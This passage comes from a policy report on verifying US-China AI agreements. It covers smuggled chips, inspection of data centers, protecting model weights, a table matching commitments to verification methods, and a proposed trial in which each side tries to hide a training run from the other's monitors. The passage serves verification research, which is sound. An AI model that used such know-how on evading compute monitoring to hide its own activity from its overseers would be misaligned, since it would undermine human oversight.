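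Smuggled chips are a legal problem as well as a technical one, because a company cannot declare them without admitting that it has them. Suspicions can also last for years. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations, and that in November 2026 the government was still arguing about whether it had acted too slowly. An agreement could offer an amnesty that gave companies 90 days to register any chip without punishment. Congress would strongly object, since this would reward buyers who had broken American law. Without an amnesty, however, the chips that inspectors most need to find would probably stay hidden.

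**Neither government would let the other's inspectors into a data center that its intelligence agencies or armed forces use.** Negotiators could exempt small military sites, but 20,000 H100s at such a site could perform 10^26 operations in about five months. A safer exemption would cover only a few thousand chips in total and let inspectors monitor the power supply from outside the fence. Harack and colleagues also propose a neutral data center, checked by both countries, where computers could examine sensitive records and reveal only whether a rule had been broken. It would be expensive to build, and each side would worry that the other had tampered with it.

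**American companies fear that inspections could let spies steal their model weights,** which would be extremely valuable to a Chinese competitor. Under Cankaya's plan, confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Inspectors would get hashes and short answers in an agreed format, and the company would see everything their equipment sent out. Engineers would erase the sealed computer's memory after each check. Inspection teams should include people from several countries, who would watch each other as well as the company.

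These precautions might satisfy an engineer, but companies would still have reason to worry about mistakes and bribery. They could accept power meters and chip counts first, since neither involves access to a model, and consider network monitors after independent hackers had spent a year or two trying to steal data through them.

### Which commitments need verification

The United States and China can exchange testing methods and warn each other of incidents without any of this equipment. Each side can judge for itself whether a testing method is useful. A false or missing warning would cause harm, but no inspection could guarantee that either side would report incidents honestly.

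The table applies the earlier distinction between talking, notifying, promising restraint and accepting verified limits to specific commitments.

| Commitment | What the other side must check | Suitable method | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold talks or exchange testing methods | Nothing | None | Yes |
| Warn of incidents | Nothing in advance | None | Yes |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | How officers approve an attack | None that both would accept | Only as a promise |
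| Keep humans involved in other military operations | Decisions across many weapons and units | None that both would accept | Only as a promise |
| Keep certain dangerous models closed | What developers publish | Watch download sites and test published weights | Yes, except for private transfers |
| Test models before release | Whether the company tested the model it released | Observers and matching hashes | Partly |
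| Register large training runs | Declared chips and how companies use them | Chip counts, inspections and power meters | Partly |
| Cap training compute | All large collections of chips and their work | All the methods together | No |
| Ban research on AI that improves itself | The work of researchers and AI agents | Resident inspectors, code reviews and whistleblowers | No |

The military pledges in this table are unlikely to become easier to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of work, because the weapons move around and governments keep their software secret. Registering large training runs is the most useful first step. If the registry turned out to be incomplete, neither country would have given up any AI progress by relying on it, and both would learn which verification methods worked.

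The United States and China could test verification methods together before reaching any agreement. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of tests. The treaty containing that limit, signed in 1974, took effect in 1990. For AI, American and Chinese engineers could put one rack of older chips in a neutral country such as Singapore and run an open-weight model on it, so that there would be no secrets to steal. Each team would try to hide a training run from the other's monitors. There is perhaps a 5% chance that both governments will support such a trial by the end of 2027, but universities could run one sooner if export rules allowed it.
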